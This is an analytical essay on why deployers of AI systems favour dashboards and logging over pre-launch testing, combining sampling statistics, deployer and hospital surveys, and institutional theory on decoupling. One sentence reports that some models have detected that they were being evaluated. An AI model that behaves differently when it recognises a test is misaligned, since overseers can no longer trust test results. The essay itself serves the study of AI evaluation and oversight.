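# Why organisations adopt visible AI safety tools and neglect verification

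## What monitoring shows and what testing shows

Companies, hospitals and public agencies now run many AI systems that they did not build. Typically the organisation buys access to a model, connects it to its own documents and customers, and is responsible for the results. It can monitor the system in use, with logs, dashboards, alerts and filters. It can also test whether the system is accurate and safe enough for the job, and hold it back if it is not. Organisations seem to do a good deal more monitoring than testing, and there are two main possible explanations. One, from a branch of the sociology of organisations called institutional theory, is that they adopt the measures that regulators, customers and investors expect to see. The other, simpler explanation is that logging costs little and is useful from the first day, while testing takes work that may never produce a visible benefit.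 Neither explanation implies that monitoring is useless or that testing is always worthwhile, and choosing between the explanations requires some idea of what monitoring and testing can each show.

An insurer that puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about their policies is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products. The company that supplies the model is the *vendor*. The legal terms differ slightly. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a deployer is a body that uses an AI system under its authority, and a "provider" is one that develops a system, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. An insurer that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own brand can be both provider and deployer.

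Suppose the chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month and gives harmful wrong answers to 0.2% of them, such as saying that a policy covers flood damage when it does not, or giving the wrong deadline for a claim. That makes about 200 bad answers a month, though chance alone would move the count between roughly 170 and 230. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies failure rate by number of queries to turn test results into expected incidents. One model in that study produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, so its expected incidents depended heavily on whether gibberish counted as a failure.

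### What the logs hold

*Monitoring*, which the software industry calls observability, means recording and watching what a system does in live use through logs, traces, dashboards and alerts. At the end of the month, the insurer's logs contain all 200 bad answers and about 99,800 others, with nothing to mark which are bad. A false statement about flood cover takes as long to generate as a true one, costs the same and triggers no error code.

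This is a general difficulty. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on a review of 87 papers and three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held with federal staff and about 200 outside experts. Participants complained of a lack of good reference answers to check live outputs against, and the literature describes such answers as often late, costly or missing altogether. (Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement after launch, including evaluation.)

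Someone therefore has to read the conversations to find bad answers. If 0.2% of answers are bad and a reviewer picks 500 conversations at random, each with one question, the chance that the reviewer finds no bad answers is 0.998 to the power 500, or about 37%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer needs about 1,500 conversations. A sample that size will contain three bad answers on average, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely, since three in 1,500 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.6%. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad answer. A reviewer who spots only half of them needs about 3,000 conversations for the same 95% chance.

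Random reading is an inefficient way to search. The insurer could start with complaints, but Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes user feedback as sparse and self-selected. Complaints would also come late, because a customer who is wrongly told that the policy covers floods may not discover the error until there is a flood.

Automatic scoring is more promising. *Evaluation* means scoring a system's behaviour against a stated standard, and *online* evaluation does this on live traffic, often with a second AI model as the judge. A judge that caught every bad answer and wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones would flag about 1,200 answers a month. A reviewer who read those would find 200 bad ones, compared with three in 1,500 random conversations. But a real judge may not be this accurate. *Evaluation concepts*, published by LangChain (which sells tools for building and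 watching AI applications), explains that online evaluators have no reference answer to compare with. They can look for rudeness, incoherence or unusual patterns, but a judge without the policy wording has no basis for marking down an answer that is fluent and courteous but false.

A *guardrail*, a filter or rule that blocks or changes certain inputs or outputs while the system runs, acts sooner but has the same weakness. hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* describes the typical guardrail as a quick, simple check, such as a keyword list or a format validator, for clear-cut failures like leaked personal data. The insurer's guardrail could stop an answer that contains another customer's policy number, but it would not stop the sentence about flood damage.

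More elaborate guardrails use a language model to judge the answer. Mozilla.ai's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) describes a team that built such guardrails for questions about asylum. Guardrails given only the text often passed answers containing facts they could not check, such as whether an aid organisation existed or a law was still in force. The team then added tools such as web search. In a demonstration with 35 participants, 90% of verdicts were the same with and without the tools, but in one case the tools turned up a factual error and the verdict fell from "pass" to "borderline".

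### What a clean test supports

*Offline* evaluation uses a prepared test set, which can include reference answers. The insurer's claims staff write questions, agree on the right answers from the policy documents and score the chatbot before any customer uses it.

How much that proves depends on the number of questions. If a system fails at rate $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)\approx -p$, so $p\approx 3/n$. This is the *rule of three*. If $n$ representative tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. The rule works well for $n$ above 30. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged its use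 on surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. The last column of the table below gives the chance that the insurer's chatbot, whose true failure rate is 0.2%, would pass every test.

| Clean tests | Failure rate they support | Bad answers a month at that rate | Chance that the insurer's chatbot passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | under 6% | up to 6,000 | 90% |
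| 300 | under 1% | up to 1,000 | 55% |
| 1,500 | under 0.2% | up to 200 | 5% |
| 3,000 | under 0.1% | up to 100 | 0.2% |

Three hundred clean tests support the claim that the chatbot's error rate is under 1%. That claim is true of this chatbot, but it is also compatible with a thousand harmed customers a month. A clean result barely helps the insurer tell this chatbot from one with half the error rate, because this one would pass all 300 tests 55% of the time and the better one 74% of the time. With 3,000 tests, this chatbot would almost certainly fail at least one.

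Test sets often start far smaller. LangChain recommends beginning with 10 to 20 good examples, and Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Early in development, each change has a large effect, so a few dozen cases are enough to detect it. But passing them is very weak evidence that a chatbot is fit for release.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to safety tests of AI models. Showing that a failure rate is under 1% takes 299 clean prompts, and many public test sets are larger than that. Kaur argues, against critics who call such tests nearly worthless, that they are good evidence about common failures. But if a failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean tests cannot shift the odds between that rate and half that rate by a factor of two.

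Besides size, Kaur requires that the test questions resemble the ones customers will ask and that success on them carry over to questions outside the set. If the insurer's product team writes 3,000 tidy questions in full sentences, the rule of three applies only to questions like those.

Repeating questions is also no substitute for asking a wider range of them. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of answers even at temperature zero, the setting that removes most of the randomness. Estimated failure rates began near zero and settled only after a moderate number of repeats. One correct answer about floods therefore doesn't show that the model will answer the same question correctly next time. But asking thirty questions a hundred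 times each still covers only thirty things a customer might ask, so it doesn't amount to 3,000 independent tests.

Kaur points out that a test needs far fewer trials if it separates safe from unsafe systems sharply. If an expert attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones (Kaur's numbers are illustrative), one failed attack is worth roughly 4,400 passive prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. This is a reason for the insurer to ask claims handlers to write questions about the clauses that customers misread. But hard, hand-picked questions don't represent ordinary traffic, so $3/n$ no longer gives the rate that customers will meet.

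Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure how likely each test question is to produce a bad output, even if it has not produced one, and extrapolate from the riskiest questions to a much larger number of questions. When they extrapolated from 900 samples to 90,000, which is close to the insurer's monthly traffic, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases they tried. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but for the insurer a factor of ten is the difference between 200 bad answers and 2,000.

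### What only one of them can do

Monitoring catches new failures in live use, including those caused by changes that earlier tests could not cover. For example, the vendor may update the model, or thousands of customers may ask about temporary accommodation after a storm, which nobody thought to put in the test set. Rao and colleagues stress that tests before release take place in controlled settings that leave out much of real use, and note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated.

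Testing before launch can stop a release, while monitoring catches a bad answer only after a customer has received it. Anthropic calls production monitoring "reactive" for this reason. It also warns that automated tests can create "false confidence" when they don't match real use, and it recommends using both. Failures found in monitoring can then become new test cases.

Neither activity by itself is *verification*, which here means gathering evidence that could show a safety claim to be false and making a decision that depends on the result. Engineers use the word more narrowly. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) defines verification as checking that a system meets its specification, and validation as checking that it suits its intended use. NIST was still asking for comments on how to define both terms in August 2026, when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon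 Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. The broader sense used here fits the insurer better, because a chatbot can meet its specification and still mislead people about floods. LangChain makes a related distinction between evaluations, which produce a score, and tests, which a system must pass before it goes into service.

### Three questions to ask of any tool

A safety measure is *substantive* if it changes decisions or conduct in a way that lowers the risk, and *symbolic* if it makes an organisation look responsible to an audience without changing the risk. The same software can be either, so a list of what a deployer has installed is not enough to tell which it is. It is more useful to ask whether the tool could detect the failure that matters, whether anyone examines its output, and whether a bad result changes a decision.

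The insurer has a dashboard that plots response times, traffic and the share of customers who click "unhelpful", but nobody reads it. Wrong answers about floods would barely change these measures. A really bad model update might, but nobody would notice. Reading the dashboard would help only if somebody knew what to do next, and one workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues found it "unclear" what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. The dashboard is symbolic if the insurer's annual report also presents it as proof of responsible AI, and merely wasteful if no outsider ever hears of it.

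Suppose instead that the insurer runs a test whose results cannot delay the launch. Claims staff carefully grade the chatbot's answers to 3,000 representative questions and find six harmful errors, about the number expected at a rate of 0.2%. But the launch date is already public and no one in the room has the authority to move it, so the chatbot goes live on schedule and the errors go into an appendix. The test is a far better measurement than the dashboard, but it protects customers no better. It also leaves the insurer with a record of having tested its chatbot on 3,000 questions.

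A bad result should not halt a release automatically, because sometimes the test is wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". After researchers corrected such faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. Someone has to read the failures before acting on them. But if an insurer reads its six errors and finds that they are real, it cannot justify launching by saying the test was wrong.

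Monitoring can pass all three questions, and it then counts as verification. For example, the insurer could draw 1,500 live conversations from its logs every month, have claims staff check them against the policy wording, and let the head of claims switch off any topic where the staff find a serious error.

Whether test results affect decisions is the hardest question to answer from outside. If a test has never delayed a launch, the deployer may be careful and its systems may always have been good enough, or it may have been willing to launch whatever the result. Outsiders can distinguish the two by looking for changes the deployer made after bad results, such as postponing a release, withdrawing a topic or reopening a vendor contract. A deployer that has tested for several years without a bad result has either been very lucky or used easy tests.

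## How many deployers monitor and how many test

The most direct comparison of monitoring and testing comes from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey about AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps and can use other software. LangChain received 1,340 responses over two weeks in November and December 2025. About 89% of respondents had some form of observability for their agents, while 52.4% ran offline evaluations and 37.3% ran online ones. LangChain's summary compares the 89% with the 52%, a gap of 37 percentage points.

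Comparing any kind of monitoring with only one kind of evaluation overstates the gap between them. 29.5% of respondents did no evaluation, so about 70% did some, which is about 18 points below the share that did any monitoring. The gap also shrinks under a stricter definition of monitoring. 62% had detailed tracing, which lets an engineer inspect each step an agent took, 10 points more than the share that did offline evaluation.

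Many respondents also had nothing live to monitor yet. The 57% who had agents in production did more of everything:

| | All respondents | Respondents with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Any monitoring | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed tracing | 62% | 71.5% |
| Any evaluation | 70.5% | 77.2% |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |

The gap for live agents is therefore about 17 points. Together, the two columns imply that about 38% of respondents without a live agent did no evaluation, which is less worrying because some of them had little to test.

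The 52% is still the better figure for how many organisations test a system before launch, because online evaluation starts afterwards. "Any evaluation" is also a low standard, which a team with 20 test questions meets as easily as a team with 3,000.

LangChain's respondents are not typical deployers. 63% worked in technology and 49% at organisations with fewer than 100 people, while 10% worked in financial services and 6% in healthcare. Small software companies whose main business is building agents differ greatly from, for example, an insurer that buys a chatbot.

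The choice of respondents can greatly change a survey's result. Cleanlab, which sells tools for catching unreliable AI output, surveyed 1,837 people in August 2025 for *AI Agents in Production 2025* and found only 95 with agents in production, or 5%. Three months later LangChain found 57%. Agents can't have spread that fast. Cleanlab screened its respondents and counted only agents that handled thousands of real interactions, and the two companies presumably reached different people as well. Either percentage describes the people who answered that survey and may be far off for deployers in general.

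### Surveys from 2026

HFS Research's *Reliable AI at scale requires trust engineering, not legacy QE* reports a 2026 survey of 101 quality and technology leaders at US enterprises, conducted with QualiZeal, a software-testing company. Asked which testing methods they used, 73% chose manual review of samples by developers or quality engineers, and 59% chose infrastructure monitoring and observability tools, the second most common answer. HFS described the monitoring tools as "not behavior-level validation", which may have put some respondents off choosing them. Only 3% said that they did not validate AI behaviour in production.

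HFS gives more prominence to a different figure, that only 15% have "a distinct, purpose-built approach for AI systems". Another 36% had made minor adaptations to their existing methods, 34% thought AI needed a different approach but had not put one into operation, and 16% used their existing methods unchanged. The 15% is therefore not the share of companies that test, since an insurer that ran 3,000 good questions through its ordinary test software might well have chosen "minor adaptations". It also represents about 15 people, and even a random sample of 101 would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from 9% to 23%. More worryingly, 57% had generative AI in production but only 31% had a formal framework for validating AI in production.

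VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys its own readers and panel members. *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), one of its surveys, covers 157 enterprises, each with at least 100 employees. Of these, 17% reported having no dedicated evaluation tool, and only about a quarter reported running real-time quality checks on live traffic. As with the HFS figure, a team without a dedicated tool may still test, for example by scoring a chatbot's answers in a spreadsheet.

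VentureBeat also asked whether organisations let some changes go live on automated evaluation results alone, with no human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share that already allow this or are building towards it in the next year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Most of the fall was among those still building towards it, whose share of all respondents went from 33% to 20%. The share of all respondents already allowing automated releases went from 34% to 27%, which could easily be chance with samples of 157 and 140.

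Even that may not be a real change of mind. VentureBeat surveyed a separate group of volunteers each month, and August's group contained more people with the final say on AI purchases. Plumb points out that the fall also appears among those buyers taken alone, from 88% to 61%. But reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and large companies don't usually change their tools that quickly. I would guess — and it can only be a guess — 

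that the two samples differed in ways that job titles do not capture.

The answers to VentureBeat's question about budgets fit poorly with the idea that deployers neglect testing. In August, respondents were asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, and 30% chose human review, 26% production observability, 21% automated evaluation and 11% safety and policy evaluation. The two kinds of evaluation total 32%, slightly more than observability. These figures describe expected growth, though, so testing budgets could still be small even if they grow quickly.

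Splunk, an observability company owned by Cisco, ran the largest of the 2026 surveys, questioning 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 56% could not measure the quality of their agents' output. These agents help engineers work out why a computer system has failed, and the engineers spend time double-checking the agents' reasoning, so the 56% figure doesn't apply to chatbots that answer customers directly.

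Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reports that 85% of Splunk's respondents thought it important to see hallucinations (answers that a model has invented), and that 58% said their organisation could monitor for them effectively. That 58% is hard to reconcile with the 56% who can't measure the quality of the output. Some respondents may have been thinking of a tool they own that has a hallucination detector, whether or not anyone has checked that the detector works.

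Most of these sponsors sell what their findings recommend. LangChain sells software for both monitoring and evaluation, and QualiZeal sells testing. Splunk announced that Cisco had bought Galileo, an evaluation company. Galileo's *The State of AI Evaluations in 2026*, a survey of more than 500 practitioners, found that purpose-built evaluation platforms achieve higher reliability than open-source ones. These commercial interests don't make the numbers false, but they may affect which ones lead the reports. LangChain led with the 52% who run offline evaluations rather than the 70% who run any, and HFS led with the 15% who have a purpose-built approach rather than the 73% who review samples by hand.

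### What the testing consists of

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or in pilot use, and surveyed practitioners about 86 such systems. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no test set with expected answers and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on live users.

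Many of the teams had people checking the output, so this result alone doesn't show a wider gap than LangChain found. Of the 31 survey respondents who reported their evaluation methods, 74% used experts, operators or end users to check whether outputs were correct, and 52% used an AI judge. In some of the interviewed teams, the agent only makes a suggestion, and an expert approves it before anything happens. If a claims handler approved every reply the insurer's chatbot drafted, the insurer would have less need for a test set.

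Some teams combined AI scoring with expert review. An AI judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts then reviewed the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample can reveal errors that the judge missed in responses it scored with high confidence.

These percentages are rough. With 31 respondents, the 74% is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Respondents could also choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show how many relied mainly on people. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and they warn against reading their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

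Deployers might also rely on their vendors' tests if the results were public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agent products. The vendors of 25 products disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no public information about third-party testing for 23. Twelve products offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached their usage limit, so some deployers can't easily monitor what they have bought.

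The index records only what vendors publish, so it would miss any tests whose results they keep private. Still, 25 of the 30 products had a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, which covers data security and related controls. Vendors publicise certificates far more often than safety results. This is closer to what the institutional explanation predicts than anything in the surveys of deployers, although corporate customers may also ask for certificates before they buy.

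### Hospitals and their own patients

US hospitals are a regulated setting where the gap might be smaller. Many use predictive AI, such as a model that scores a patient's risk of readmission. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) describes local evaluation, or testing a model on the hospital's own patients, as essential for validating safety and effectiveness. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* explains that a model's performance depends heavily on its training data and may be worse for some patients.

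In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. MedTech Dive reported that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 61% of those had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias.

The 61% probably leaves out hospitals that tested only some of their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal data brief, used the same survey. They found that 63% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and another 17% had evaluated some or a few. By 2024 the first group had grown to 71%:

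| 2024, hospitals using predictive AI | All or most models | Some or a few | Don't know | None (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated for accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% | about 3% |
| Evaluated for bias | 57% | 17% | 21% | about 5% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% | about 3% |

Hardly any hospital reported doing no testing. It is more troubling that at 15% of these hospitals, the respondent did not know whether anyone had checked the models' accuracy, because the American Hospital Association had asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. About half of hospitals did not respond. Chang and colleagues weighted the results for characteristics such as size and ownership, but weighting can't correct for any hospital that did not respond because it had little testing to report.

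In these figures, hospitals test more than they monitor, the reverse of LangChain's result. Much of the difference probably comes from how the questions were worded. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes the 2024 question, which asked what proportion of a hospital's models had been evaluated on local data for accuracy, for bias and through monitoring after implementation, so monitoring here is a form of evaluation. A hospital that logs every risk score but never compares the scores with patient outcomes has observability in LangChain's sense, but it should not count as monitoring here. The answers also don't show whether hospitals tested accuracy before launch.

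Hospitals are only slightly ahead on testing alone. Of the hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least some models for accuracy, while 77% of LangChain's respondents with live agents did some evaluation. The hospitals' tests had to use local data, which is a higher standard. But predictive models are easier to test than chatbots, because a hospital can compare a readmission score with whether the patient came back, while a generated summary of a consultation has no such answer to check against.

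That difference matters more now than it did in 2024, because the 2024 testing figures do not cover generative AI and many more hospitals now use it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that drafts clinical notes from recordings of consultations.

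Regulation may still affect who is responsible. In the hospital survey, 66% of hospitals had a committee or task force accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and only 3% chose none of the listed people or bodies. In Splunk's survey, 38% of respondents said their organisation had not clearly decided who was responsible for monitoring AI. Cleanlab found that 42% of regulated enterprises planned to add oversight features such as approvals, compared with 16% of unregulated ones, though these were only plans, from a total sample of 95 people.

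Resources seem to matter as well. Chang and colleagues found that larger hospitals, members of multi-hospital systems and customers of the leading records vendor were more likely to report local testing. These hospitals face much the same rules as small independent ones, so regulation can't be the reason they test more. They may have more staff who can run tests, or more help from their vendor.

### What the surveys did not ask

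LangChain's survey would count an insurer as both monitoring and evaluating even if nobody read its dashboard and its test couldn't delay a launch. The surveys mainly provide evidence on the first of the three questions that separate substantive from symbolic practice, which is whether a tool could detect the failure that matters.

A few survey answers come close to showing whether anyone examines the output. In the HFS survey, 73% review samples by hand. In LangChain's survey, 59.8% of the respondents who run evaluations use human review, which is about 42% of all respondents. But neither survey shows how much people read. A reviewer who looks at 20 conversations a month counts the same as one who reads the 1,500 that the insurer would need.

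VentureBeat's question about automated releases comes closest to measuring the third, whether a bad result changes a decision. The answers show whether a good test result is enough to release a change, but not whether a bad result would stop it. An organisation that keeps human approval may have a reviewer who blocks bad releases or one who approves everything.

VentureBeat also found in August that 61% of respondents whose organisations test before deployment had seen an AI system pass its tests and then fail a customer within the past year. This shows that tests miss some faults, but not how often they catch them, because the figure excludes systems that failed a test and never launched. To find that out, researchers would have to ask respondents when a test result last delayed or cancelled a launch.

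## Why organisations keep formal safety measures apart from their work

An insurer that tests its chatbot but launches it whatever the result has paid for information it does not use. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave a reason why organisations might do this routinely, and why many would prefer not to test at all. They wrote about organisations such as schools, hospitals and government agencies, but the institutional explanation for the gap between monitoring and testing is based on their argument.

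### Meyer and Rowan's argument

Meyer and Rowan distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its departments, job titles, policies and programmes) from the work its staff do day to day. Researchers kept finding organisations where staff often broke the rules, nobody carried out the decisions, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. These findings conflicted with the usual view that formal structure exists because it coordinates the work. If it doesn't control the work, there must be another reason so many organisations have it.

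Meyer and Rowan's explanation starts with beliefs that most people in a society share about what a properly run organisation has. Laws, courts, professions and public opinion support these beliefs. Meyer and Rowan call them "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether the structure improves the work, though a myth in this sense may be true. A safety department may well prevent accidents, but a large factory needs one either way, because it would look negligent without one.

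An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains *legitimacy*, meaning that regulators, customers, investors and peers accept that it is acting properly. Meyer and Rowan point out that a company needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, "regardless of their enforcement". Economic forecasts help to convince investors even if nobody reads them, and when a plan fails, managers can use the forecasts to show that they were prudent. The insurer that put its chatbot's errors in an appendix could use the appendix in the same way. Adopting these structures is also easy, because the parts come ready-made. A modern example is a monitoring dashboard bought from a software company.

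These structures often conflict with the work because they apply general rules to particular cases. A curriculum set by the government, for example, may not suit the children in a particular classroom. Different parts of society also want incompatible things. Suppose the insurer requires a person to review every high-risk answer. Its staff then have to decide which answers are high-risk, and the reviews conflict with the marketing department's promise of replies within seconds.

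Meyer and Rowan consider four responses to a formal structure that doesn't fit the organisation's work, and find a drawback in each. An organisation that refuses to adopt the structure loses legitimacy. One that follows the rules rigidly and cuts itself off from outsiders soon can't deal with the people it depends on. Admitting the mismatch or promising reform discredits the structure.

According to Meyer and Rowan's proposition 4, organisations *decouple* their formal structure from their work, because forcing the work to match the structure would cause conflict and damage their legitimacy. Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review of four decades of research, *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (2017), describes a radical reform at Swedish Rail that managers expected to cause near chaos. The managers formally carried it out, and to their surprise the trains ran almost exactly as before. The operating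 departments had cooperated willingly so long as the reform did not affect their work.

An organisation that has decoupled its formal structure from its work can't rely on inspection to show that all is well, so people have to assume it. Meyer and Rowan's Proposition 5 is that the more an organisation's structure comes from society's beliefs, the more elaborately it displays confidence and good faith to its staff and to outsiders. Consistent with this, Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a study by Fiss and Zajac in which the firms that had not carried out a change of strategy proclaimed it most fervently. Meyer and Rowan do not regard the displays as fraud. Staff who believe in the organisation work hard to solve problems informally, and trusting them may be the best way to get that effort.

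### Why evaluation is a threat

Proposition 6, which matters most for AI, is that such organisations try to minimise inspection and evaluation by both their own managers and outsiders.

Organisations keep formal safety measures apart from their work mainly because an evaluation might find problems. Before it tests its chatbot, the insurer can truthfully say that it has a responsible AI policy and knows of no serious problem. If the test finds harmful errors, the insurer knows of a serious problem and has a written record of it. This leaves the insurer worse off, even though nothing has changed for its customers.

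Evaluation also lowers morale before anyone sees the results. If everyone is supposed to be acting competently and in good faith, an inspection implies that someone may not be. Meyer and Rowan note that the US federal government liked to evaluate social programmes run by states, local authorities and private bodies, but usually did not evaluate those entirely under its own control. They thought the evaluations were partly meant to undercut the other authorities.

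An organisation that can't avoid evaluation may turn it into a ceremony, or set goals that evaluation can't show it has missed. Hospitals, for example, "treat, not cure, patients", in Meyer and Rowan's phrase, and try to ignore information about cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and governments often accept credentials at face value, because a stable relationship with the organisation is easier to maintain than a programme of inspections.

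There is less evidence for proposition 6 than for decoupling itself. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite work showing that organisations which decouple try to conceal it. But they treat the larger claim, that whole groups of organisations become opaque to avoid evaluation, as an untested prediction.

Meyer and Rowan meant their argument to apply to some organisations more than others. They describe a continuum from producers whose output customers can easily judge to organisations like schools, whose success depends on meeting society's expectations. Carmakers are closer to the first end because customers and governments can inspect each car, while "legal action cannot as easily discredit a high school graduate".

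In organisations built around efficiency, managers inspect the work, evaluate each unit and make sure that "output quality is continually monitored". Meyer and Rowan expect decoupled organisations to avoid this kind of monitoring, so the 89% of LangChain's respondents who had observability should not all be counted as engaged in symbolic practice. If they use their traces to find and correct bad answers, they are monitoring quality as the carmakers do, and the high figure counts against the institutional explanation. A dashboard of response times would not count against it, because response times do not show whether the answers are good.

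An organisation can also move along the continuum. Meyer and Rowan argue that American schools once gave specific training that people judged by strict standards, and came to offer vaguer services that people judge by certificates. An insurer could do something similar by changing how it describes its chatbot. A false statement about floods is plainly a failure if the website says that the chatbot answers questions about cover, but it is much harder to say what would count as a failure if the website says that the chatbot offers "general guidance to support your insurance journey".

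### Why organisations in the same field grow alike

Meyer and Rowan explain why one organisation adopts a structure for show. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), tried to explain why its neighbours end up with the same structure. They saw a paradox, in which managers act rationally to change their organisations and in doing so make them more alike. They gave three processes that could cause this:

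- *Coercion*: a government or a powerful customer demands a particular practice. A large client might refuse to buy from any supplier without a security certificate.
- *Imitation*: managers who don't know what works copy organisations that seem successful. This should be common in AI, where few deployers are sure what a good safety programme looks like.
- *Professional norms*: people with the same training take the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next. An engineer who used a tracing tool in one job will probably want it in the next.

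None of these processes favours dashboards over tests. A client could demand test results, and engineers could come to regard a launch without a test set as unprofessional. Pressure to be alike therefore can't by itself explain why organisations adopt dashboards and neglect tests. Something else must make dashboards more attractive, such as outsiders who reward them and never ask about tests, or the danger that Meyer and Rowan saw in evaluation.

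Whether organisations converge is also less certain than the theory's popularity suggests. Beckert (2010) argues that the same three processes can drive organisations apart. Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that few researchers had tested for convergence, and that their tests measured different things. In a study of public organisations in the UK, most complied with the pressures on them, but far fewer converged on a common practice. One meta-analysis, however, found that all three pressures make organisations more alike.

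Most researchers have instead studied how quickly a practice spreads. This is weaker evidence, because organisations also copy practices because they are useful or because someone subsidises them. Boxenbaum and Jonsson say researchers need separate evidence that norms, beliefs or laws have changed to show that legitimacy is the cause. The surveys of AI deployers contain very little such evidence.

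### Two kinds of decoupling

Meyer and Rowan describe organisations that have a policy but don't carry it out. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), call this *policy–practice decoupling*. They argue that *means–ends decoupling*, in which an organisation carries out a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose, has become more common and more important.

Suppose the insurer's policy requires a test before each release. Policy–practice decoupling occurs if the team skips the test whenever it is busy. Means–ends decoupling occurs if the team always runs the test, but its 3,000 questions are all tidy sentences unlike anything a customer would type. An auditor who checked only whether the team had followed the policy would detect the first problem but miss the second.

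Policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out, needs some freedom from scrutiny. Organisations do this less when a government or an important customer is watching closely. Boxenbaum and Jonsson list circumstances that favour it, including when managers doubt that the practice works, when pressure comes from an authority the organisation distrusts, and when top executives have enough power to resist their board.

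Means–ends decoupling can happen under heavy scrutiny. It is most likely where it is hard to tell which measures lead to which results, so outsiders check whether the organisation followed the procedure. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in their systematic review *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, argue that growing monitoring and control push organisations from policy–practice decoupling into means–ends decoupling. The organisations put real effort into policies they had adopted for show, but still miss the goal. For example, the UK police service introduced part-time working, but the number of part-time posts barely rose.

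Bromley and Powell add that organisations in this position become more complicated, constantly reform themselves and often divert resources from their main goals. For example, an insurer might add another committee and another quarterly report after each chatbot scandal in the news. These would involve real work, but claims staff would still have no time to read the chatbot's answers.

Means–ends decoupling is a useful description, but it supports institutional theory less than it seems to, since a safety measure can fail simply because its designers made a mistake. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, ask whether the idea still belongs to the theory. Legitimacy would be part of the explanation only if the organisation kept the measure because outsiders approved of it, even after its own staff had good reason to think it didn't work.

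This caution applies to the research on AI. *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Horneber, 2025) reviews earlier studies of responsible AI, the usual name for policies and methods that deal with AI's ethical, legal and social risks. It finds both kinds of decoupling and gives a large role to the people who work on AI, some of whom push for new practices while others protect the existing ones. But Horneber started from institutional theory and used it to interpret the studies. The review therefore shows that the theory can account for the findings, but leaves open whether a simpler explanation based on costs would do as well.

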